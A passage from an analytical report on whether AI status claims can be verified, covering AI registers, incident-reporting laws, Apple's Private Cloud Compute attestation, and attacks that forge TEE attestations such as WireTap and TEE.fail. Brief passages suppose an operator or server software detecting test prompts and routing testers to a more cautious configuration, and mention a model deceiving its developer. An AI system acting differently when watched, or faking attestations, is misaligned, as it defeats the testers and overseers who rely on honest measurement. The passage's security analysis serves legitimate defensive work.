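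Developers need dummy data to test a website, so none of this reflects badly on the eventual register. But the invented entries have a name, a category, a status and a date, just as real ones will, so a tidy table is little evidence that its entries are real. Only the identity checks at enrolment will distinguish real entries from invented ones.

### Which EU duties apply now

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5, so its date did not change.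 Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* treats the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026.

The registration duty is best described as formally in force, but it is hard to see how a provider could comply while the database is unfinished. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission would not open the register until the second half of 2027, although the duty might already have begun. *The View from Brussels # 27-2026* (2026), a newsletter from the trade association eco, noted confusion about when companies should start registering. A provider could also argue that it has nothing to register yet, because the Section 1 rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Commission's general guidance gives that date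 for the Annex III obligations and does not mention registration separately.

Many systems may never have to enrol. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new start dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Once one unit has gone on sale, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quoted Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable gave companies an incentive to launch their riskier products early.

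The exemption is especially hard to apply to hosted AI, because an operator may change an assistant's weights, filters and instructions every week, whereas a lift keeps its design for years. Somebody will have to decide when a series of small updates adds up to a significant change. A register of code digests would at least show when each update happened.

### China, Canada and New York

China makes enrolment a condition of offering many public chatbots. Article 17 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The filing follows 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The provider submits its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, and must then display its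 filing number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the public information. It has ten working days to report a change in the filed information and twenty to cancel the filing after closing the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024.

Unlike the EU's form, the Chinese procedure includes a test of behaviour. TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, called for a bank of at least 2,000 test prompts. Reviewers would sample at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The provider could run the test itself or hire someone else to run it. Unacceptable answers included political speech that the government bans, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a pass is not a safety result in the sense most outside readers would expect. The regulator's public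 list leaves out the scores. If the reviewers counted harmful answers as Assistant A's tester did, harmful-answer rates of 2.4% and 6.1% would both pass, and the public entry would look the same.

China can cut an unregistered service off from its users. The authorities can order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules, and Article 20 of the measures requires the regulator to arrange technical action against services from abroad that do not comply. Of these registers, China's comes closest to a browser's refusal. The danger is that a government with this power can block systems it dislikes by declining to register them.

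Canada's register covers only the federal government's own use of AI. *Canada Launches First-Ever Public Register Tracking AI Use Across Federal Government* (Werner, 2025) reports that it opened with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, some dating back to 1994. Each entry gives the system's purpose, a description, its current or intended use, and whether the government built it or bought it. The register leaves out low-risk AI in common commercial tools, such as spell checkers. It includes early research projects as well as tools in daily use, so an entry does not by itself mean that a system is running. The government planned to hold public consultations in 2026 and then have departments update the register regularly.

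A citizen can learn a good deal from a government register about whether a department uses AI at all, but much less about whether a tool behaves the same way today as it did last week.

New York enrols companies under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act covers large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The state has already opened registration for them. Registration identifies who is responsible for Assistant A if its operator is large enough to be covered, but not which version is in service.

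### How soon the law requires news

Registers change slowly because their authors designed them to identify systems. Several newer laws set deadlines for particular kinds of news.

| Law | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
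| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Undergo an independent audit | Every year from 2028 |
| China, algorithm rules (since March 2022) | Report a change in filed information | 10 working days |
| EU, AI Act | Keep the database entry up to date | No set number of days |

Even the 72-hour deadline is far from live reporting, because it applies only to serious events. California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident by outcomes such as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A rise in Assistant A's harmful-answer rate from 2.4% to 6.1% between noon and three o'clock would not qualify by itself. The GPT-4o update probably would not have qualified either. If it had, the company could have taken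 the full 15 days and filed its report eleven days after withdrawing the model.

Developers' incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. The public is due an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors poorly will have less to report than a careful one. A reader who compared only the number of incidents might wrongly conclude that the company with poor monitoring was safer.

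The transparency reports required by SB 53 come closer to a public status claim. A developer must publish one before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Signatures and logs can't impose such penalties, but they can help prove in court what a company stated. Like a system card, however, the report is tied to a release, so an unannounced change to a filter may not trigger a new one.

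Of the laws in the table, only the Illinois law adds an outside auditor for frontier developers. An annual audit could show whether a company's reporting is generally trustworthy, but it can hardly confirm what was running on a particular day unless the company kept records that nobody could alter in the meantime.

### Safety pages that companies run themselves

None of these laws requires an operator to publish how often its system currently gives harmful answers, so readers depend on pages that companies publish voluntarily. The best known is OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, which the company updates on its own schedule from its own tests. It opened in May 2025 with scores for harmful content, resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), factual errors and following the right instructions.

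The page is weakest on old figures. OpenAI said at the launch that it would change its tests as older ones stopped revealing differences between models. Replacing such tests is good science, but readers may then find no comparable score for last year's model. People outside the company cannot be sure whether OpenAI removed a score because it had become uninformative or because it was embarrassing. Anyone who wants to know what the page showed last month depends on copies that someone else happened to save.

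A company could fix that cheaply by entering each version of the page in a public log before it goes live, though the tests would still be its own. However, the voluntary page contains numbers about behaviour, which the public entries in the official EU, Canadian and Chinese registers all lack.

### The dispute over registers

Supporters of registers start from accountability. McKernon and colleagues compare an AI register with the registration of companies, which requires each company to name an agent who can receive legal papers. A lawsuit or enforcement action can begin only when there is someone to serve with those papers. The same applies to safety claims. A court would have nobody to summon over a claim from the invented Lakeside Institute, whereas a registered provider has given its address and the name of a person authorised to represent it.

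A register also lets regulators penalise a provider by revoking its registration. This is a serious penalty if customers may not use unregistered systems, as in Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, or if the state can have a service blocked, as in China. Without such a rule, losing a registration is mainly embarrassing, and regulators have to rely on fines.

A fair criticism of registers is that entries go stale. A provider has good reason to complete the form before launch but little reason to update it afterwards. McKernon and colleagues' twice-yearly confirmation helps, but an operator can confirm an inaccurate entry as easily as an accurate one. A better remedy would be for entries to expire. If each confirmation lasted a day, software could treat yesterday's entry as missing, and an operator that stopped confirming would lose its status without any decision by a regulator. Daily confirmation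 would be impractical for a 13-item form but easy for a signed line containing a version, a code digest and a date.

The argument over burden has already changed the EU's law. The Commission proposed ending registration for systems that their providers had exempted from the high-risk category. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators saw it as a loophole. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies warned that the proposal would undermine accountability and public trust. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that negotiators restored the duty in May 2026.

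The final law instead shortened the form, removing the list of countries and the summary of the provider's reasons for the exemption. This seems to save providers little work, since they must still write down their assessment and show it to national authorities on request. Outsiders lose more, because they can see which exemption a company claims but no longer see the reasons, which they would need to dispute it.

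Cost is a weaker objection to registration in general. McKernon and colleagues propose asking mainly for information that developers already have, and requiring them to maintain entries for only the most capable models in each family. While drafting the AI Act, the Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it. For the rest, filling in a registration form is a small part of the expense of assessing a high-risk product.

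Unregistered systems are the harder problem. Hadfield and colleagues argue that registration helps to expose them, because most honest companies will comply and those that do not will stand out. But a register does not show which systems are missing from it, so someone has to find them first, and a person who runs a downloaded model on a private computer may never use a registered provider. A duty on customers would work fairly well for commercial services but hardly at all for private use. This gap matters less for live status claims than for policing, because readers can disregard claims from systems that are not enrolled.

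In more dangerous fields, registration involves checks as well as forms. McKernon and colleagues note that officials in the US programme for the most hazardous germs and toxins inspect laboratories to confirm what they disclose, and run background checks on key staff. An AI register with similar scrutiny would be more useful to outsiders than one in which companies describe themselves, but it would cost far more and could cover fewer systems.

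None of the registers described here lists the people who test AI systems. The closest is the EU's scheme for notified bodies, which includes an official list of who may assess which products. The 2026 amendments added codes for the kinds of AI that a body is competent to assess, including one for generative systems and one for emerging types such as AI agents. Among the uses in Annex III, the scheme currently covers only biometric systems, and the bodies certify compliance before a product goes on sale. If the EU extended the list to laboratories that test systems in service, and published each laboratory's public key beside its name, a reader could check that an approved laboratory had signed the 2.4% figure. The machines that run an assistant need a separate enrolment procedure, and the most developed example comes from a company, Apple.

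## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the identity of running software

Private Cloud Compute is the server system that Apple uses for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle. Apple announced it in June 2024 and released it that October. Before a device sends any personal data, it checks that the server is running software listed in a public log, and if the check fails, it sends nothing. The device therefore automatically checks an identity claim about an AI server every time it uses one.

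Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives privacy as the reason for the design. A large model can only process unencrypted requests, so Apple could not use the encryption that hides iMessage conversations from its own servers. An ordinary cloud service can promise not to keep the requests it processes, but outsiders can't check the promise, and a software update might break it by accident. Administrators also tend to have emergency access that lets them copy data during an outage. Apple wanted to make keeping or copying the data impossible instead of just forbidding it. Mortensen (2025), who sells a similar service to other companies, gives the example of SSH, the usual tool for logging in to a remote machine, in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*. Deleting SSH prevents logins that would still be possible if there were only a rule against using it.

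### One request from phone to server

Suppose someone asks Siri a question that the phone's own model can't answer. The phone then does the following:

1. It puts together the prompt, the name of the model it needs and a few settings, and holds them back for now.
2. It contacts Private Cloud Compute through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. Instead of a user name, it presents a single-use token. Mortensen compares the token to an arcade coin, which a machine accepts without knowing who bought it.
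3. It receives a short list of servers that are probably free. Apple's load balancer, the program that shares out the work, picks them without knowing who is asking.
4. It obtains an attestation for each server and checks two things: that Apple has certified the machine, and that the code digests in the attestation match a release in the public log.
5. It encrypts the request, then locks the decryption key separately to the public key of each server that passed.

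One of those servers unlocks the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The public key in step 5 has to belong to the machine the attestation describes. Otherwise a dishonest server could show a valid attestation and have the phone encrypt the request with somebody else's key. Apple's machines keep the matching private key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the chip, which Apple designed so that nobody can copy the key out.

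An attestation describes the software that a server loaded when it started, which may have been weeks ago. Apple keeps the attestation informative about the present by preventing later changes to the software. The server runs only code on a list that Apple signed for that machine, and nobody can add to the list until the next restart. The server also can't compile new code, and it has no remote shell or debugger. Without such restrictions, an operator could attest to harmless software and then load something else.

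Apple could still cheat, because it writes the phone's software, runs the servers and publishes the log, but it would probably leave traces. If it logged a version of the server software that spied on users, researchers would see a new entry and expect to receive the corresponding software. If it changed the phone's software to skip the check, the change would be in software that researchers can examine. Apple could also try to show a false log to one particular person, but the relay and the anonymous token make that person hard to identify.

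### Enrolling a server

An attacker might run the published software on a machine with altered hardware, and the code digest would still be right. Apple therefore checks each server's hardware as well. At the factory, it lists the server's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare records from independent sources, while an observer from outside Apple watches. A server that passes receives a certificate for a key rooted in a number unique to its chip, and phones send nothing to a server without a valid certificate.

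EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit that Apple commissioned, describes the last stage. People from three separate Apple teams must take part in each ceremony to issue certificates, which may cover thousands of servers. They use a program that runs five checks on each server. The program compares the server's software with the approved values in the public log, so the log controls which servers join the fleet as well as the phone's later decision. The certificate authority stays offline, and the program also checks that the authority's signing hardware has issued no certificates outside a ceremony.

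EY concluded that these controls worked effectively from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Apple rents space for some of its servers from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and EY did not examine those companies' physical security. EY wrote the report for Apple's management, its enterprise customers and members of its security research programme. Anyone else must agree not to rely on the report before reading it.

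Even so, Apple's procedure is much stricter than the government registers, where providers describe their own systems. Apple inspects each machine, several teams have to agree, and an outsider watches. But Apple also decides which machines to admit. Mortensen points out that users still depend on Apple's supply chain and on how it generates the servers' keys. In his hypothetical example, every server has the same easily guessed private key, so the phone's checks still pass but don't protect users.

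### What researchers can inspect

Phones won't accept a production release until its digest is public. Apple promises to publish the software images of every such release within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates come out if that is sooner. A release could therefore enter service, misbehave for four days as the GPT-4o update did, and be withdrawn long before anyone outside Apple had a copy. Researchers could still examine it afterwards, because its entry would remain in the log and Apple's promise would still apply. For live status claims, this means a phone can confirm which software a server is running when nobody outside Apple may yet know what that software does.

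Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the published server software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can check that the log is consistent, download and start a release, send it requests, alter it and observe the results. Apple has also published the source code of some important parts, including the program on the phone that enforces the log check, under a limited-use licence.

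Apple also pays for reports of flaws, with a top reward of $1 million for a remote attack that lets someone run any code with any privileges. It pays up to $100,000 for a way to make a server run code that its attestation doesn't cover. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher using the public research environment found a serious flaw and earned $150,000. A server running the flawed release would have passed the phone's check, because its digest would have matched the log. The log let outsiders obtain the flawed software, but finding the flaw took a person with time and skill.

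Some critics doubted from the start that Apple would release enough. In June 2024, *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, cited the cryptographer Matthew Green, who found it unclear how much of the machine-learning code researchers would be able to audit. Trail of Bits had its own reason for concern, having shown an attack that swaps a model's weights as the model loads. Apple's design protects model files against alteration in the same way as code. However, its list of what it will publish includes the operating system, applications and other executable programs but doesn't mention the weights of the models in service, and the research environment comes with demonstration models.

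### Apple's software on Google's machines

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on servers that Apple had designed. On 8 June, MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported Apple's announcement that the system would run in Google's data centres as well as on Apple's own servers. The new versions of Apple's models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and using software tools, would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres.

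The Secure Enclave exists only in Apple's chips, so Apple had to provide the same guarantees using other companies' parts. Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine from the owner of the computer it runs on, and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to the graphics processors that run the model. Google's Titan chip checks that the machine starts with the right firmware. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google and Apple wrote open-source software for the layer underneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

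Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the Private Cloud Compute fleet. A doctored server swapped in on the way to the data centre should have no entry. The ledger can't show that a listed machine is still in good order. Apple's announcement does not mention factory photographs or an outside observer for these machines, so it is unclear whether they are enrolled as strictly as Apple's own servers. EY's audit doesn't help, because the period it covers ended more than a month before the announcement.

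For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestations that rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the chip or key that starts a chain of signatures. To falsely attest that an approved release was running, a thief who had obtained the key that Intel's chips use to sign attestations would therefore also need a matching attestation from another vendor's hardware, such as Google's Titan chip.

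The rule fits Apple's purpose of keeping data private. Anyone who wanted to prove that a content filter was running would need to extend the rule. A filter that fails to stop harmful answers may have no way to leak data, and in that case Apple's wording would not require a second root for it.

Apple also added its own safeguards to the chip makers' isolation. It keeps the servers' attested keys in a separate virtual machine that takes no outside input. A dedicated process reads each incoming request first. The shared software that runs the model restarts at short intervals, so an attacker who got in would not stay for long.

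### Progress since June 2026

Apple wrote in June that it would add these protections gradually over a summer preview period, but it gave no dates for individual ones. The service was already in use. When the extension was announced, NVIDIA said its chips were now running models for Private Cloud Compute. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that by 6 July some apps on iOS 26, the version of the iPhone's software then in general use, were sending data to Google's servers. Some people's requests may therefore have reached Google's machines before all the protections were in place. The phone asked users for permission, but this did not tell them which protections were on that day.

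iOS 27 has since come out with a new version of Siri that uses Private Cloud Compute. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* explains that users can export a report of the requests their phone has sent there.

Apple had also promised to update its security guide, the long technical description of the system, later in the year to cover the Google machines. An updated guide was online by 14 August. *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, a page on the policy archive ConductAtlas, records a copy from that day and no change up to 21 October. The saved contents list has new chapters on agents, speech and image generation, but none named after Google Cloud, NVIDIA or the hardware ledger. Other chapters may cover the subject, but judging by the chapter titles, Apple had not yet published the full account it promised, and outsiders could not tell from the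 titles whether all the protections were in place.

One of the new chapters, "Transitive Trust", covers requests that need more than one server. The phone checks the attestation of one server, and that server then checks the others on the phone's behalf. This suits an AI agent that calls several tools, each on its own machine, because the phone may not know at the start which machines the job will need. But the user's evidence about the later servers depends on whether the first server's software checked them properly.

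### Trusting several vendors

The move to Google's data centres drew two kinds of criticism. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who thinks Apple needed Google's AI and then had to find a way to use it without damaging its own reputation for privacy. He may be right about the motive, but the motive has little bearing on whether the protections work. Sandhu also asks a harder question, which is what happens when a government makes a demand that Google has to obey and Apple would not.

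Developers had similar practical worries. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, one asked on Apple's developer forum what evidence users can get about where a particular request was processed, and whether companies in regulated industries can rely on their data staying in one region. InfoQ notes that Apple and Google have not disclosed which Google regions take part.

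Apple says its requirements are the same on Google's machines as on its own, and that its devices trust only software Apple has approved, whoever owns the data center. The trade journalist Jim Carroll describes this as separating ownership of cloud infrastructure from trust over data. If the design works, a government that orders Google to hand over someone's conversation with Siri will get encrypted data that Google can't read. Apple also promises to publish all the software for these machines and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which goes further than a simulation on a Mac.

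This is a better answer to a government's demand for data than to a demand for help tampering with the machines. Google has the machines, so a government could try to make it tamper with them, and physical attacks on trusted execution environments are possible. The ledger and the two roots of trust should make such tampering harder and more likely to be detected. For the most sensitive components, users of the Google machines may even depend less on any single chip maker than users of Apple's own servers, where Apple both makes the chips and operates the machines. However, users of both kinds of machine still depend on Apple to approve the software, regardless of how many vendors are involved.

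Google also runs a private AI service, Private AI Compute, which uses Gemini models on Google's own chips. When it launched in 2025, Google relied mainly on an outside auditor's review of the design and planned deeper independent checking for later, whereas Apple had made outside checking a basic requirement. The review, by NCC Group (2025), included the code that matches server software against a transparency log and the relay that hides users' addresses. The two services also differ over memory. Apple's core rule is that a server keeps nothing after it has answered, although its updated guide allows one kind of agent a limited memory between requests. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) set out plans for protected memory on Google's servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that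 follows users*, says this would give assistants continuity across a person's devices. Stored memories make a code digest less informative about behaviour, because two people could get different answers from identical software.

### Code identity and model behaviour

If Assistant A ran on a system like Apple's, its users would not have to rely on the words "version 7", because their phones would confirm that an enrolled machine had loaded a particular logged release. Such a check would have settled much of the argument over whether Anthropic had quietly changed Claude 3 in 2024. It would not add support for the 2.4% figure. Apple does not claim that its attestations show how a model behaves, and EY states that it gives no assurance about the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.

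Apple's updated guide has a chapter on settings and downloaded files that can change how a server behaves while it is running, so identifying the server's software does not fully establish its behavior. Apple reasonably allows such changes, since restarting a whole fleet to change one setting would be wasteful. But anyone who used the design for AI status claims would have to log each change to these settings.

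Apple's privacy rules also make behaviour harder to measure from the inside. An operator that keeps no conversations can't review them later to count harmful answers or check what the assistant told someone who complains. Only metrics that Apple specified in advance can leave a server. A harmful-answer rate for such a service would have to come mostly from test prompts sent from outside.

The same rules would also help outside testers. In Apple's design, the load balancer can't identify the user or read the prompt, so it can't single out testers and send them to a more cautious configuration. The software on the server does read the prompt, and might still detect a well-known test question. But that software is in the log, so researchers could search it for code that treats test questions differently. The same behaviour would be much harder to find in a model's weights, because there would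 be no line of code that shows it.

Other operators would find the design hard to copy. Mortensen says that engineers lose many of their usual debugging tools, and that a company selling a customer 2,000 tokens of use has to count them, which is hard when it can't link requests to customers. Abuse is harder to spot for the same reason. Each request also passes through about six layers of encryption, though he doesn't say how much delay this adds. Most of these difficulties come from keeping users anonymous and their data secret. An operator that only wanted to prove which software was running could leave out the relay and the anonymous tokens and keep the enrolment, the attestations, the log and the refusal. But its testers would then be as easy to recognise as anyone else with an account.

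## Forged attestations and the protection of signing keys

Anyone who checks an attestation relies on its signature, so a thief who copies the signing key can forge attestations. Ordinary verification software will accept a forgery even if the protected machine it describes doesn't exist. In 2025 researchers copied such keys from Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### From the chip to the reader

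AMD's SEV-SNP is a TEE that isolates a whole virtual machine from the owner of the computer. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain where its attestations come from and how to check them:

1. At the factory, AMD fuses a secret into each processor. Software is not supposed to be able to read it.
2. The processor derives a signing key from this secret and the version numbers of its firmware, the low-level software that runs its security functions. A security update to the firmware therefore gives the chip a new key.
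3. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key. An intermediate AMD key signs that certificate, and AMD's root key vouches for the intermediate one. The root key stays in hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without releasing it.
4. A virtual machine requests an attestation and supplies 64 bytes of its own, such as the reader's nonce. The processor signs these together with the code digest and the firmware versions.
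5. The reader's software follows the certificates up to AMD's root, then checks the signature, the nonce and the code digest. It should also reject firmware below a minimum patch level and any certificate that AMD has revoked.

AMD ties a chip's signing key to its firmware version to limit the damage from a theft. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the method. In simplified form, if *s* is the chip's secret and H is a hash function, the key for firmware version *v* comes from applying H to *s* 255 − *v* times. Someone who has the value for version 10 can hash it once more to get the value for version 9, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 11. If thieves exploit a flaw in version 10, AMD can fix it in version 11, and readers can reject reports signed with keys for older versions.

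That precaution doesn't help if the thief has the key for the current version. To pass off an unprotected computer as the server that runs Assistant A, the thief can write an attestation with version 7's code digest and the latest patch level, then sign it. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the thief can sign each new one as it arrives. One chip's key is enough to impersonate any number of servers, since verification software normally accepts every genuine chip. The thief may even be Assistant A's operator, which has the machine in its own building and could gain from a false status claim.

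### WireTap and TEE.fail

On 30 September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack in which they took an attestation key from Intel's SGX, a TEE that isolates a single program. The attack required physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, adds that the theft took under 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain network, which sent them a secret meant only for trusted machines.

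WireTap worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory. Four weeks later, an overlapping team extended the result to current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report taking attestation keys from machines that Intel rated "UpToDate", its highest status, again with equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier researchers had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The keys let the team sign false statements for both SGX and TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected.

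Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's attestation without stealing an NVIDIA key. Once they could forge the Intel statement, they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then passed the NVIDIA check while running a chat interface for a language model outside any TEE. A user of Assistant A could have seen valid Intel and NVIDIA attestations even though the model was running on an unprotected machine.

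On AMD's newest server chips, the team extracted signing keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is different from extracting AMD's attestation key, but it still matters to measurers, because a laboratory that kept its own signing key in a rented TEE might lose it to anyone who could access the machine.

### What the chip makers will fix

Intel responded to WireTap by saying that its memory encryption doesn't cover physical attacks of this kind, and that it didn't plan to list the attack in the public catalogue of security flaws. It held the same position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because Intel indicated that no update could change the encryption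 hardware in existing processors.

This position is defensible for companies that sell to cloud customers, who mainly fear intruders and rogue administrators. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the cloud company as manager of the software but relies on the same company not to attack the hardware. That assumption is awkward for live status claims, because an AI operator with its own data centre controls the hardware and is also the party that readers want to check.

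The chip makers do have a working procedure for software flaws. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company releases new signed components and how readers can use attestation to confirm that a machine has them. At least once, AMD has also provided mitigations for an attack it considered out of scope, a different physical attack covered in its August bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). AMD released most of these mitigations months before the bulletin.

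Two other attacks reported in 2026 are more serious for cloud customers because neither needs physical access. Shen and Qin extracted the fused secret, *s*, from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Anyone who has *s* can compute the key for every firmware version, so requiring the latest patch does not prevent forgery. AMD had patched the flaw that gave them initial access, but no patch can replace a fused secret once it has been extracted. A scheme for AI status claims would do best to stop accepting Milan chips.

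The other attack, called Fabricked, let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported a success rate of 100%. Shen and Qin write that AMD has responded to flaws of this kind with updates that carry higher version numbers. In such cases, requiring a minimum patch level is useful if the reader's software enforces it properly.

### The WhatsApp audit

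Software that checks attestations can fail even if nobody steals a key. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, processes users' encrypted messages inside AMD and NVIDIA TEEs so that it can offer AI summaries without being able to read the messages. It hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) reports 28 issues, eight of high severity.

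In one serious fault, the server loaded settings after the TEE had computed the code digest, so a malicious insider could have used them to run extra code while the attestation stayed valid. The digest also omitted the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, and a malicious host could have used false tables to access private messages. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the tables at startup. The same gap would let Assistant A's operator weaken its content filter without changing the attested version.

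WhatsApp's app also read the patch level from the firmware's own report, so compromised old firmware could report a newer patch level. Meta switched to the patch level in AMD's certificate, which is trustworthy because AMD issues each certificate for one chip at one patch level.

The attestation also lacked proof of freshness, so an attacker who had broken into a TEE once could have saved its attestation and connection keys and used them to pose as a WhatsApp server indefinitely. The attestation now includes a random value from each connection.

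Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four more. It explained in the audit report why it left the other eight, all minor, unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the faults as gaps in implementation, not in the idea of a TEE, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes. It recommends testing with deliberately malicious inputs, which would have caught many of the faults Meta had. Ordinary readers of a status page cannot notice such faults, so the software that checks attestations for them also needs an outside audit.

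### Where the machine is and who may enrol it

Restricting access to the hardware is the most direct protection against a physical attack. The Ritual essay says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. An outsider would struggle to attach equipment to a server there, but a bribed employee might manage it, since the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes according to the essay.

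A standard attestation doesn't show where the machine is. Google publishes the startup software for its protected virtual machines, so someone could run it in a basement and get an attestation that looked as if it came from Google. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS add their own signatures to show that a machine is on their premises. Google did not do this for ordinary protected virtual machines when the essay appeared, though it was reportedly working on it.

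The WireTap researchers recommended limiting enrolment by "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes" and requiring further permission. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the two attacks either had such limits already or added them. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. Meta has limited which processors WhatsApp trusts, and it publishes the identities of authorised machines in external logs. An AI scheme could do the same, so that outsiders would see whenever an operator added a machine.

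A list of individual chips works only if the attestation identifies the chip. AMD lets cloud companies use an alternative signing key whose certificate leaves out the chip's identifier, because some don't want to reveal which machine a customer is using. A status scheme would have to refuse attestations signed this way or accept the cloud company's word about the machine.

Intel is developing a standard way to state who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The signature comes from the owner, a cloud company or whoever manages the machines, not from Intel. A first tool is out, but according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel), it only extracts a machine's identity. The Ritual essay found no equivalent for AMD.

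Such a statement would help a bank confirm that its rented server belongs to the cloud company it pays. It would help a reader of Assistant A's status page much less if the operator owned the machines, because the operator could truthfully sign for them and still tamper with them. The reader would need a signature from an independent landlord or inspector. Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, sends people to verify in person that machines are where their owners claim. This evidence is more independent, but somebody has to vouch for every processor, and the project's public register was not yet searchable when the essay appeared.

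### Several roots of trust

Apple's rule of two independent roots of trust works only if both attestations come from the same machine. In the TEE.fail experiments, the NVIDIA attestation was genuine but came from another computer. A register of which processor and graphics chip share a machine would make it harder to use another computer's attestation in this way.

Vendors can also be less independent than they look. The Ritual essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the chips they sell, and that the US government could secretly order them to hand those secrets over. Using two American vendors protects well against the theft of one vendor's secrets but poorly against a government order that binds both. For most consumer assistants, theft or tampering by the operator seems more likely than such an order.

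### Short-lived keys and revocation

People who sign safety results can change their keys as often as they like, unlike a chip, which keeps its fused secret for life. A laboratory could keep a long-term key offline in a hardware security module, use it each morning to certify a new key for that day's results, and delete the day's key at night. Someone who stole one day's key could not use it to sign the next day's results, but an intruder who stayed in the laboratory's network could steal each new key and continue signing.

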